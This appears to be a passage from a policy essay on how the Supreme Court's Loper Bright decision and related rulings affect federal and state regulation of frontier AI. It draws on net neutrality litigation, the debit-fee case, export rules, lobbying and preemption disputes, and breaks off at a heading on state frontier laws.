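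Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) suggested the ruling might be the "final chapter" in twenty years of litigation. That is likely in practice but not certain in law. Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of the four groups, says the decision conflicts with two other appeals courts' rulings and expects to take the issue to the Supreme Court in a future case. A later FCC could also issue a new order, and a court outside the Sixth Circuit would be free to disagree with Griffin. But that court would have to find that "telecommunications service" was the best reading, and such a ruling would make it hard for the next Republican FCC to switch back.

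Congress could end the dispute by amending the Act. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2024 order, called for such a law after the ruling. A 2022 bill would have defined broadband as a telecommunications service, while several earlier bills would have enacted basic net neutrality rules without making broadband companies common carriers. None passed. Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025) describes federal legislation as unlikely in the near term, which leaves the matter to states with their own rules, such as California.

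### What the case can say about AI

Supporters of *Loper Bright* can argue that technology companies need to know which rules will apply to them for longer than one presidential term. The Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025) calls the Sixth Circuit's decision "a straightforward reading of the Communications Act". Among the critics, Law Dork's *Sixth Circuit strikes down net neutrality rule* stresses that three judges, rather than an executive branch headed by an elected President, now decide how to classify broadband. New America's *Sixth Circuit Net Neutrality Ruling Weakens Consumers Protections* (2025) adds that the FCC has lost authority over network security as well as consumer protection.

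The supporters are right that the decision stopped the FCC's reversals, but it is harder to argue that the statute required the answer the court gave. The Ninth Circuit had thought the best reading of the same Act made cable internet a telecommunications service, and Scalia, who was generally skeptical of regulation, had read it in much the same way. Different judges applying *Loper Bright* might have fixed the opposite classification just as firmly.

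It is also uncertain whether the end of Chevron changed the outcome. The 2024 order would have had a good chance under Chevron, because the Supreme Court had already called the definition ambiguous. Barnett and Walker's data suggest that Chevron made an unusually large difference in the Sixth Circuit. But that court suspended the order in August 2024 because it found that net neutrality was probably a major question that needed clear authorisation from Congress. The judges could have struck down the order on that ground with Chevron still in force.

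The net neutrality case is a poor guide to questions that no older statute clearly covers. Congress had put the FCC in charge of communications and supplied two definitions, so the court only had to choose between them. No federal statute classifies frontier models this way, so a court would first have to decide whether an older law such as the Defense Production Act applied at all.

A closer parallel would be the Food and Drug Administration classifying a chatbot that answers medical questions as a medical "device". The agency has a mandate and a statutory category to apply, and a court could settle the chatbot's status for later administrations, as the Sixth Circuit did for broadband.

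Even then, a fixed definition can lead to different classifications as products change. In 1998 the FCC classified DSL, a fast connection over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit saw no conflict with its own reading, because DSL at that time was only a connection and customers got their internet access separately. The Food and Drug Administration could likewise argue that a new version of a chatbot is a medical device even if a court had ruled that the old one was not.

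An agency's room for such arguments depends on how the court words its test. Under Griffin's reading, any service that lets people retrieve data from the internet is an information service, however they use it. The FCC's view that customers now see broadband mainly as a conduit therefore made no difference. This may do little harm with broadband, which still carries data between customers and websites as it did in 2005, only faster. But a frontier model can acquire abilities within months that legislators never considered, and an equally rigid reading of an AI statute could stop fitting the technology long before Congress amended it.

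## Legal certainty for AI developers

Both sides in the deference debate say their approach gives businesses more stable law. Justice Gorsuch blames *Chevron* for "constant uncertainty and convulsive change", citing net neutrality as his main example. In his view, a company could never treat an agency's current reading of a statute as final, because the next administration might change it. The Supreme Court majority agreed that *Chevron* left people who plan around agencies "in an eternal fog of uncertainty". Under *Loper Bright*, a court's best reading should last until Congress amends the statute or a higher court disagrees.

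Critics reply that nobody knows the best reading of a statute until a court announces it, and that courts in different regions may disagree. Daniel Hemel, a law professor whom Bressman and Stack cite, expects fewer "flips" by agencies and more "splits" between appeals courts. Many splits would last for decades because the Supreme Court hears so few cases. Chevron helped prevent splits because judges who would have read a statute differently could all uphold the agency's reading.

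### How often agencies reversed themselves

Gorsuch and the majority gave prominent examples of agencies changing their positions, but no figures on how often this happened. Bressman and Stack believe their study is the first to count these changes.

Bressman and Stack searched for D.C. Circuit decisions between the start of 2004 and the start of 2024 that upheld a notice-and-comment rule at Chevron's second step. After such a decision, the agency knows it may choose a different reading later, so if Chevron encouraged reversals, they should be easy to find among these rules. Bressman and Stack found 96 decisions and traced what each agency later did to its rule. They counted a reversal only if the agency adopted an interpretation wholly inconsistent with the one the court had upheld.

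They found three:

- The Federal Communications Commission reclassified broadband in 2024.
- The Department of Labor decided in 2003 that certain union bodies made up of public-sector locals had to file financial reports. It returned to its earlier view in 2010.
- The Department of Education used graduates' debts to judge whether career courses prepared students for "gainful employment". It dropped that test in 2019 and brought it back in 2023.

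Net neutrality arguably belongs on the list twice, because the D.C. Circuit had also upheld the 2015 order that the commission later repealed. Counting it twice would make four reversals in 96 decisions, still only about 4%. Agencies made smaller changes to most of the other rules, such as correcting errors, moving deadlines or amending parts unrelated to the disputed interpretation.

The sample covers only one appeals court and one kind of agency action, rulemaking, whereas Gorsuch first made his argument about an agency's decision in an individual immigration case. It also excludes rules nobody challenged and rules an agency replaced before a court could uphold them. A rule the court upheld in 2023 had little time to be reversed before the study appeared in December 2025.

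Bressman and Stack also define a reversal narrowly. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit accepted the Fish and Wildlife Service's view that it could remove protection from part of a species. The service took the grey wolf off the endangered list almost everywhere in 2020, then restored it in most states in 2023 after a court order. Bressman and Stack do not count this as a reversal, because the service never gave up its reading of the statute, even though the rules changed for ranchers. *Loper Bright* does nothing to prevent policy changes of this kind.

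The study is strong evidence that agencies did not routinely reverse readings that courts had upheld. It gives less assurance that any one contested rule would last, because all three reversals came after the White House had changed parties, and a rule on frontier models would probably divide the parties more than most of the 96 did.

### Old rules and new plaintiffs

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court made old rules easier to challenge. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018. In 2021 it sued over a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that caps the fee a large bank may collect on a debit card payment, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *After Supreme Court Victory Opens Courthouse Doors, Corner Post Prevails on Remand*. Challengers usually have six years to sue under the APA, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), six justices held that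 this period begins when the rule first injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. Justice Jackson warned in dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court invites ‘tsunami of lawsuits’ over federal rules*.

Corner Post then won its case. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to consider the "incremental cost" of processing a particular transaction and ignore costs not specific to one. The Federal Reserve thought that some costs fell into neither group and that it could choose whether to count them. On 26 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit unanimously disagreed. It read "incremental cost" as the cost of processing one more transaction, which excludes fixed costs.

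Under that reading, a bank that buys fraud-detection software for a flat price cannot count the expense, while a bank that pays a contractor for each transaction can. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve’s 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* (2026) notes that this might encourage banks to outsource the work even when outsourcing costs more. The court acknowledged that the same expense could be fixed at one bank and incremental at another, but held that the statute required the distinction.

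The D.C. Circuit had upheld the same rule under Chevron, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur of Reg. II* (2026). A Kentucky district court upheld it again in 2025, and that case is before the Sixth Circuit. Cato Institute's *It’s Time to Get Rid of Debit Fee Price Controls* suggests the disagreement could reach the Supreme Court. In a brief to the Sixth Circuit, the American Bankers Association (2026) and its allies argued that rejecting the Federal Reserve's reading would harm companies that had long relied on the rule.

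The banks' complaint is a good reply to Gorsuch. The Federal Reserve kept the same reading for fifteen years until a court rejected it. The ruling did not set a new cap, so banks and shops do not know what fee will replace the old one. They also do not know exactly when the change will come, because the parties have 45 days to seek a rehearing. The decision takes effect only when the court issues its formal mandate, ordinarily a week after that period ends or after the court refuses a rehearing (ConsumerAffairs, *Court strikes down debit-card swipe-fee cap, opening door to lower merchant costs*).

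Corner Post could matter a great deal in AI, where new companies appear every year. If an agency issued a rule on frontier models in 2027, a company that first came under it in 2033 could sue until 2039. Established developers that disliked the rule could support the newcomer's case. Congress can prevent such late suits by setting a fixed deadline in the statute. For example, challengers must bring certain claims under the Clean Water Act within 120 days of the agency's action (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

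An earlier victory in court may not protect an agency's rule either. Appeals courts differ over how closely they should follow their own past readings of statutes. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the First, Second, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits give those readings extra weight to varying degrees, while the Fifth and D.C. Circuits have recently declined to treat them as especially binding. The D.C. Circuit's position matters most because it hears so many challenges to federal rules.

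### An 18-month training programme

Suppose a lab plans to spend a year training a model and six months preparing it for release. In the month training starts, the Department of Commerce issues a rule that requires ninety days of outside testing before a frontier model is released. The department bases the rule on an older statute that does not mention AI, and an industry group sues at once. The legal regime determines what the lab can rely on.

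| Legal situation | What the lab can rely on | What could still upset its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron, before a ruling | Courts will probably accept the department's reading if it is reasonable | A new administration delays or replaces the rule |
| *Loper Bright*, before a ruling | The rule is binding unless a court suspends it | A court prefers another reading, or a new administration acts first |
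| *Loper Bright*, after conflicting rulings | Very little beyond the short term | The Supreme Court takes the case, or the department writes a narrower rule |
| A new statute in which Congress defines the key terms | The words of the statute | A dispute about how those words apply to this model |
| A new statute that lets the department define them | The department's current definition, which courts will probably uphold | The department changes the definition |

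The lab might not get a ruling in time. In April 2024 the Department of Energy changed how car makers could use electric vehicles to meet fuel-economy standards. The Eighth Circuit struck down that rule about 17 months later, in September 2025, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Eighth Circuit Decision Striking Down Biden EV Subsidy Highlights Loper Bright’s Impact* (2025) describes. On the same timetable, the lab would learn one month before its planned release whether the testing rule was valid.

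A lawsuit could have taken just as long under Chevron, but the lab could have predicted the result with more confidence. A full reversal by the department would also have been unlikely within 18 months, because contested rules usually take years to write. Gorsuch's argument is therefore stronger for long-lived investments such as data centres, which may have to earn back their cost under several presidents, than for models, which may be obsolete before the next election.

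The chance that the rule survives in court can affect how much the lab spends on safety. Suppose building the outside tests into the programme from the start would cost $50 million, and adding them at the last minute would cost $80 million, including the cost of a delayed release. If the lab prepares early, it spends $50 million whatever the court decides. If it waits, its expected cost is $80 million multiplied by the chance that the rule survives. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average when that chance is below 50/80, or 62.5%.

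At Barnett and Walker's win rates for notice-and-comment rules (74.4% under Chevron and 54.3% without it), waiting has an expected cost of about $60 million under Chevron and $43 million without it. The lab would therefore prepare early under Chevron and wait without it. But it would prepare early under either regime if doing so cost only $25 million, or if it already planned to run most of the tests for its own reasons. The end of Chevron is thus most likely to reduce spending on expensive tests that a lab would not otherwise run.

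Conflicting rulings would make planning even harder. When an appeals court sets a rule aside, the decision usually applies throughout the country, even if another appeals court has upheld the same rule. A lab could then release its model without the tests the rule required. But the Supreme Court might restore the rule a year later, so the lab would have to decide whether to keep its testing plans ready for the next model.

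A statute with its own definitions would give developers the most certainty. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines "deploy," so a developer could read the definition before training a model. If Congress instead let the department define the word, a later administration could change it. Congress could limit that risk by applying new definitions only to models whose training began after the change.

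### The AI diffusion rule

Some of the sharpest changes in AI policy have had nothing to do with how courts read statutes. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule on exports. The rule let close allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China largely shut out. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

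Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A company planning a data centre in a country subject to the limits had to redo its plans in January and again in May.

No court caused either change. The 2018 export-control statute gives the executive wide power to decide which goods need a licence, and it exempts those decisions from ordinary APA review. *Chevron* could not have protected the rule from a President who did not want it, and nor could *Loper Bright*, since even the best reading of a broad power to restrict exports lets the government restrict less. Only Congress could have made the policy more durable, by writing the limits into law or making them harder to withdraw.

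### What developers want and how uncertainty affects them

Not all companies welcomed the end of the diffusion rule, despite the upheaval the rule had caused. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had opposed it from the start, but Anthropic had argued in April 2025 for keeping it with some changes and stronger enforcement. Both companies cared about what the rule required as well as whether it would last.

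Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that he wanted a single, light-touch federal framework that his company could understand, and that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be difficult. Anthropic said it preferred federal regulation too, but in September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53 because it expected AI development to continue before the federal government acted. It argued that a legal duty to disclose safety practices would keep competition from pushing developers to disclose less.

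These statements show what companies ask for in public, and a company has a reason to call a law it dislikes "uncertain". Still, Altman's request would be easier to meet with a clear statute than with a return to Chevron.

Legal uncertainty may reduce investment. Richard Pierce, who had long defended Chevron, argued in 2021 that investors heavily discount a project's returns when they fear the government will change its policy. He gave this as a reason to abandon the doctrine. Aaron Nielson, another law professor whom Bressman and Stack cite, argues that slow rulemaking can encourage investment because companies know an agency will find it hard to change course. In his view, the procedures that delay new safety rules also protect companies that relied on the old ones.

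Some broader economic evidence supports Pierce's concern. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found in 2016 that greater uncertainty about economic policy was associated with lower investment in industries that depend heavily on government, such as defence, health care and finance. They measured uncertainty by counting newspaper articles, which does not separate doubts about court rulings from doubts about elections or budgets. Their work also predates the boom in frontier AI.

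Nobody seems to have measured how legal uncertainty affects spending on AI safety, and it could raise or lower it. A developer that expects a court to strike down a testing rule may put off paying for the tests. A developer that is unsure how a court will interpret a law with heavy penalties may run more tests than the law turns out to require.

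## Whether the change favours deregulation or industry influence

Bullock expected people who want light regulation of AI to welcome the end of Chevron. Many supporters of *Loper Bright* deny that it favours either side, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls the decision "agnostic on policy outcomes". A related dispute is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Companies can try to influence agencies, legislators and courts, and *Loper Bright* changed how much they gain from influencing each.

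### A neutral test with uneven effects

The change is arguably neutral, because an agency that wants to weaken a rule has also lost the protection of *Chevron*, which in 1984 upheld a Reagan-era loosening of Clean Air Act rules. *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes Kevin Minoli, a former acting general counsel of the EPA, as saying that courts filling gaps in statutes will sometimes decide in favour of regulation. It also describes a ruling that supports him. In June 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a Biden-era limit on fine particles in the air, even though the Trump administration's EPA had switched sides and asked the court to use *Loper Bright* to strike it down.

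In November 2026 a judge in Alaska restored a right-of-way of about a million acres that protects caribou habitat. The Interior Department had cancelled it because it read the relevant statute as putting oil and gas leasing ahead of conservation, and the judge held that the department had misread the law (Owens (2026), in *Alaska Judge Restores 1M-Acre Caribou Habitat Protections*). Neither agency would have been sure of winning under Chevron, but both cases show that judges will reject a deregulating agency's reading of a statute.

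One argument that reduced deference favours deregulation is that agencies need deference most when they write rules applying old statutes to new problems, whereas an agency that wants to do less can often do nothing. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and they are very lenient when an agency refuses a request to make a rule. But courts can review the repeal of an existing rule much as they would a new one.

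About six months after the ruling, NOTUS's *Why Donald Trump's Judicial Picks Will Be the Most Powerful Judges* reported that experts expected it to affect Democratic presidents more than Republican ones. Craig's early finding that lower courts were much harsher on new rules than on other agency actions fits that expectation. Sometimes the statute itself favours deregulation. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Eighth Circuit held in the 2025 *Zimmer Radio* case that a power to "modify" certain media rules did not let the Federal Communications Commission tighten them.

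The test is therefore neutral, but its effects depend on what rules already exist. Courts can protect fifty years of environmental regulations from a hostile administration. Federal law has almost no such regulations for frontier models, so for now judges can block new AI rules but have few existing ones to protect.

### Judges, parties and 83 cases

Judges could also apply the new rule in a partisan way. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026), by Arvind Salem, Federico Holm and James Goodwin, looks for signs of this in the 91 cases Goodwin and Holm had already collected. They left out five cases that precedent had settled, two decided by magistrate judges, whom presidents do not appoint, and one that upheld an older reading based on Skidmore respect. They sorted the remaining 83 by the judge's party and the party of the administration whose reading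 was in dispute.

Their theory is that judges have some choice about how to describe a statute. Agencies mostly lose when a judge calls the text clear and mostly win when the judge finds that it gives the agency discretion, so a partisan judge would tend to find clear text in the other party's cases and discretion in their own party's. Ryan Mulvey's hostile reply, *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026), quotes the results.

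| Judge | Whose reading | Cases | Text clear | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Democratic | 39 | 12 (31%) | 7 (18%) |
| Republican | Republican | 14 | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) |
| Democratic | Republican | 12 | 2 (17%) | 3 (25%) |
| Democratic | Democratic | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) |

Republican judges behave as the theory predicts when they review Democratic readings, but Democratic judges do the opposite when they review Republican ones. The Center for Progressive Reform calls the findings preliminary and says the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

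That warning is too mild, because the partisan pattern among Republican judges amounts to a single case. They called the text clear in 15 of their 53 cases. Those 15 split 12 to 3 between the two parties' readings, and would have split 11 to 4 if the judges had called the text clear at the same rate for both.

A larger difference is that Republican judges found the text clear about twice as often as Democratic judges did (28% of cases against 13%), whichever party's administration had written the reading. That could be chance, or it could reflect the greater confidence many conservative judges have in text and dictionaries. Even if it reflects a method, that method would have been applied mostly to Democratic policies in this period, because 57 of the 83 readings came from Democratic administrations.

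Mulvey makes some of the same criticisms. He notes that almost 3,000 district court decisions now cite *Loper Bright*, though many do so only in passing. He also notes that the study does not compare the number of challenges with the number of rules each party issued. He doubts that challengers picked friendly judges, since district courts assign cases at random. But some courthouses have only one or two judges, so a challenger who files there can largely choose the judge.

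Mulvey thinks most of the challenged readings were Democratic because Democratic administrations are more likely to have stretched their authority by relying on ambiguity or silence in statutes. He therefore concedes much of the case for a tilt, because if he is right, the decision burdens Democratic rules more.

The evidence of partisan division is stronger for the major questions doctrine, which a licensing rule for frontier models would also have to survive. Natasha Brunstein of New York University surveyed 21 cases in which judges applied or discussed the doctrine in challenges to Biden-era actions. Democratic appointees upheld eight of the actions and Republican appointees struck down nine, so 17 of the 21 followed party lines, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *At End of Term, Court Pummels Agencies in Four Landmark Cases*.

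### Deregulating by the best reading

The Endangered Species Act forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes to "harm", "hunt", "shoot" or "trap" it. For decades, regulations defined "harm" to include serious habitat damage that actually killed or injured wildlife. A landowner who cleared a forest where a protected owl nested could therefore break the law without touching the owl. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), by six votes to three.

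In July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service repealed their definition of "harm". The Department of the Interior (2026) said the repeal was "based on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright". The agencies adopted much of Justice Scalia's dissent from *Sweet Home*. According to National Law Review's *FWS, NMFS Rescind Longstanding ‘Harm’ Regulatory Definition* (2026), they interpreted "harm" in light of the other verbs listed with it, which describe deliberate acts against particular animals, and noted that a different section of the Act deals with habitat.

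They did not need *Loper Bright* to attempt this, because Chevron also let agencies change their readings. But they stand to gain more from the new argument. If the courts agree that the Act never covered habitat damage, a later administration cannot restore the old definition unless Congress changes the law.

The agencies also run a larger risk, which is that a court could hold that the old definition was the best reading and so make habitat protection harder to repeal than it was under Chevron. Jane Davenport of Defenders of Wildlife, which is suing, told Stevenson that *Loper Bright* made the best reading "the court's job, not the agency's job". *Loper Bright* also left *Sweet Home* in force. The agencies reply that *Sweet Home* called the old definition reasonable but did not make it compulsory. Delcianna Winders of Vermont Law and Graduate School points out that the 1995 majority analysed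 the text itself, using dictionaries, rather than merely deferring.

The repeal took effect on 14 September 2026, and the Justice Department asked for judgment in four of the lawsuits on 7 October. Fortozo (2026), in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, reports that 21 attorneys general are also suing. The administration hopes to use the same approach widely. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to review their regulations in light of *Loper Bright* and other decisions, and to repeal unlawful ones without notice and comment where they could. One commentary on that plan, carried by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, found it "strange to treat Loper Bright as an agency-empowering decision".

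Express delegation can also help deregulators. A week after repealing the "harm" definition, the Fish and Wildlife Service stopped automatically protecting newly listed threatened species. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026) notes that the Act lets the service issue the protections it considers "necessary and advisable", so a court is likely to treat the change as a choice Congress left to the agency. An AI statute with the same wording would likewise let a reluctant official require little.

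### How companies influence agencies, Congress and courts

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A few companies each have a lot at stake in a rule, while the public's interest is spread over millions of people who hardly notice it. This imbalance exists whichever institution makes the decision, but companies use different means to influence each one.

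| Institution | Companies' main means of influence | Effect of losing Chevron |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Technical information, comments on drafts, jobs for former officials | A friendly reading is worth less, while a threat to sue is worth more |
| Congress | Lobbying, draft wording, campaign money | Precise wording in a statute is worth more |
| Courts | Choice of case, court and timing, and money for lawyers | Judges decide more of the questions that matter |

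Agencies need information that companies have. In Wendy Wagner's study of EPA rules on toxic air pollution, industry contacted the agency informally more than a hundred times as often as public-interest groups did before a proposal appeared. The imbalance could be worse for frontier models, because much of what is known about an unreleased model comes from its developer. Officials may also hope to work for a developer later, and an agency short of engineers may have to recruit them from the companies it oversees. Even without bribery, an official who hears mainly from developers may come to see the subject as they do.

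*Chevron* made this kind of influence more valuable, because a company that persuaded an agency to adopt a lenient but reasonable reading could expect the courts to accept it. Environmental groups lost the 1984 case because the Court accepted such a reading. Today they could ask a judge to adopt the stricter one. To that extent, *Loper Bright* protects the public against a captured agency.

The change also strengthens companies that oppose a strict agency. Suppose a testing rule would cost a developer $100 million. At Barnett and Walker's rates for notice-and-comment rules, a court would reject the agency's reading 26% of the time under Chevron and 46% without it. The expected value of suing, before legal fees, rises from about $26 million to $46 million. These figures probably overstate the change, but the agency knows that a lawsuit is now a more serious threat and may weaken its draft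 to avoid one.

Federal judges are hard to capture by the usual means because they have life tenure, receive no campaign money and do not meet one side in private. But in 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained how frequent litigants can shape the law by settling cases likely to set a precedent against them and fighting those likely to set a favourable one. A developer with many products and good lawyers can do this, whereas a person hurt by one model usually cannot.

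Groups that litigate for a cause can choose cases too. According to a partisan press release on Common Dreams, 21 organisations linked to the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo urged the Supreme Court to end Chevron. Their briefs do not prove that they changed any justice's mind. Defenders of Wildlife litigates in the same courts on the other side, but federal courts require plaintiffs to show an injury before they will hear a case, and a safety group would often struggle to show that a lax AI rule had injured it.

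The end of Chevron reduces the influence companies have through friendly agencies and increases the influence they have through Congress and the courts. For frontier models, the second effect is probably greater at present. No federal agency yet has a general AI statute that it could interpret in developers' favour, and companies that want no new federal rule can block one in Congress or the courts.

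### Money and safety bills

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models as a state legislator. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

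This spending would probably have grown under Chevron too, since AI became a much bigger business and a bigger political issue in those years. It still shows that moving decisions to Congress does not remove industry from them, and that developers disagree with each other. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not join Anthropic in endorsing California's SB 53.

The companies agreed more on two California bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary AI safety standards and sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country.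 Gizmodo called the bills industry-approved, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* had described SB 53 in similar terms a year earlier.

People who see industry capture here can argue that a company may support a voluntary standard because it makes a binding one seem less urgent. Developers also know the most about how to test their models, so they will have a large say in what the standards contain. An auditor that depends on a few developers for its income may hesitate to fail one of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave far too generous ratings to the products of banks that paid them.

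Companies can also have good reasons to support a sound rule. A developer that already pays for careful testing benefits if its competitors have to pay too, and the public benefits if the tests work. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont began to support international limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer. It expected to sell substitutes, and the limits were still a great success. OpenAI said in its statement on the California bills that it would work on ways to decide when AI development should slow or stop, though such a promise is easy to make.

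The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture should show what policy would have served the public, that the industry worked to change it, and that these efforts moved policy away from the public interest. Nobody has yet shown all of this for SB 813 or AB 1405. Approval from OpenAI and Anthropic is a reason to examine the bills closely, but it does not prove that the companies weakened them. The register in AB 1405 looks like the more useful safeguard because it directly addresses the independence of auditors. The effect of SB 813 will depend on who sits on the commission and whether companies adopt its standards.

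### Expertise under presidential control

For most of the last century, Congress tried to protect some regulators from political pressure by limiting the President's power to dismiss them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, normally had five members, no more than three from one party. President Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not bar the President from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the main precedent for independent agencies. Chief Justice Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a different kind of institution, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme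 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The National Constitution Center reports that his companion decision did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve governor.

The ruling strengthens Justice Kagan's argument that courts should defer to agencies because they answer to an elected President, which now plainly holds for the FTC. But it weakens her argument from expertise. FTC engineers may know as much about language models as before, but the commissioners who decide whether to act on their advice can lose their jobs for displeasing the White House. In an earlier dissent in the same dispute, Kagan warned that the President could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*).

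Independence never reliably protected agencies from capture. A commission that few voters watch can come to favour the industry it deals with every day, and a President who wants to be re-elected, or wants his party to win, may resist a company that a commission would indulge. But a developer with friends in the White House can now seek leniency from the FTC more easily, and commissioners from the other party cannot count on staying long enough to object in public.

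*Loper Bright* partly limits what such a company can gain. A President can order the FTC to read "unfair or deceptive" narrowly, but a court does not have to accept that reading, and a sudden change made on political instructions would receive little weight under *Skidmore*. But the President can also tell the commission to bring fewer cases, and courts will hardly ever intervene in that decision.

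The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would work in a department that the President already controlled before *Slaughter*. The private assessors would be the main source of expertise outside his direct control, though they would depend on the same department for their licences.

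## Whether authority over frontier AI moves to the states

A developer that persuades the White House to leave it alone must still obey state law unless federal law displaces it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by statute. A federal agency can also do so, but only within the powers Congress has given it, so a court that reads those powers narrowly leaves states freer to regulate.

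Suppose the Department of Commerce used an old statute to require thirty days of testing before a developer released a frontier model, and declared that no state could require more. If the courts accepted the department's reading of the statute, a state's sixty-day rule would be invalid. If they rejected it, they would strike down both the federal rule and the ban on stricter state rules, and developers in that state would have to test for sixty days.

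Courts sometimes relied on Chevron to decide disputes of this kind. Federal law lets a national bank charge customers in every state the "interest" that its home state allows. A federal regulator read "interest" to include late fees, and in *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996) the Supreme Court deferred to that reading, so a Californian could not use her state's law to challenge a South Dakota bank's late fees.

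State governments disagreed about whether to keep Chevron deference. *State Attorneys General Will Dominate Post-Chevron Litigation* (Taylor, Nolette and Frey, 2026) describes how one group of attorneys general told the justices in *Loper Bright* that Chevron helped federal agencies use unclear statutes to override state law. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, called the patchwork of state rules that might follow Chevron's end "a feature, not a flaw". Another group wanted to keep Chevron because states run many programmes jointly with federal agencies and can plan better if courts uphold the agencies' interpretations.

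### How states kept net neutrality and cheap broadband

When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in late 2017, it also tried to bar states from adopting their own. California copied the repealed rules into state law anyway. In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. When the FCC classified broadband as an information service, it gave up its power to require net neutrality and, with it, the power to stop states from requiring it.

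Broadband companies then challenged the California law directly, arguing that the FCC had chosen light regulation as national policy and that states had to respect that choice. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) by comparing two Supreme Court cases. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Secretary of Transportation could have banned large tankers from Puget Sound and decided not to, so Washington State could not ban them either. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), Congress had given the FCC no power over how states set local telephone rates, so the FCC could not override them. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that an agency's decision not to regulate binds the states only if the agency could have regulated, so broadband resembled the Louisiana case.

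New York went further than California and set prices. Its 2021 law requires internet companies to offer poor households a basic connection for no more than $15 a month, or a faster one for no more than $20. The companies argued that because the FCC's classification of broadband was entitled to Chevron deference, the policy behind it should bind the states. The Second Circuit's *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024) calls this a "Chevron-squared strategy". Chevron allowed the FCC to choose between two categories, but not to put broadband in one and keep the powers that came with the other. Several of the companies had lobbied for the classification, and two of the three judges declined to save them from "the foreseeable legal consequences of their own strategic decisions".

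The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in December 2024 (Broadband Breakfast, *Supreme Court Refuses to Disturb N.Y. Low-Income Broadband Rate Law*, 2024). The companies asked again after the Sixth Circuit's net neutrality ruling of January 2025, and the Court refused again (Free State Foundation, 2025).

Both appeals courts ruled while *Chevron* was in force, so the states won without *Loper Bright*. That decision made their position more secure, because the Sixth Circuit relied on it in holding that broadband falls outside the category in which the FCC can block some state rules.

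The same reasoning applies more simply to AI, since no federal agency has general power over frontier models. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said his agency might be able to block "heavy handed" state AI laws, but Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts were doubtful. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that nothing in the Communications Act seems relevant to AI. National Law Review reports that twenty-three attorneys general, including those of Utah and Tennessee as well as California and Illinois, told the FCC in December 2025 that it had no authority to block state AI laws.

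### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

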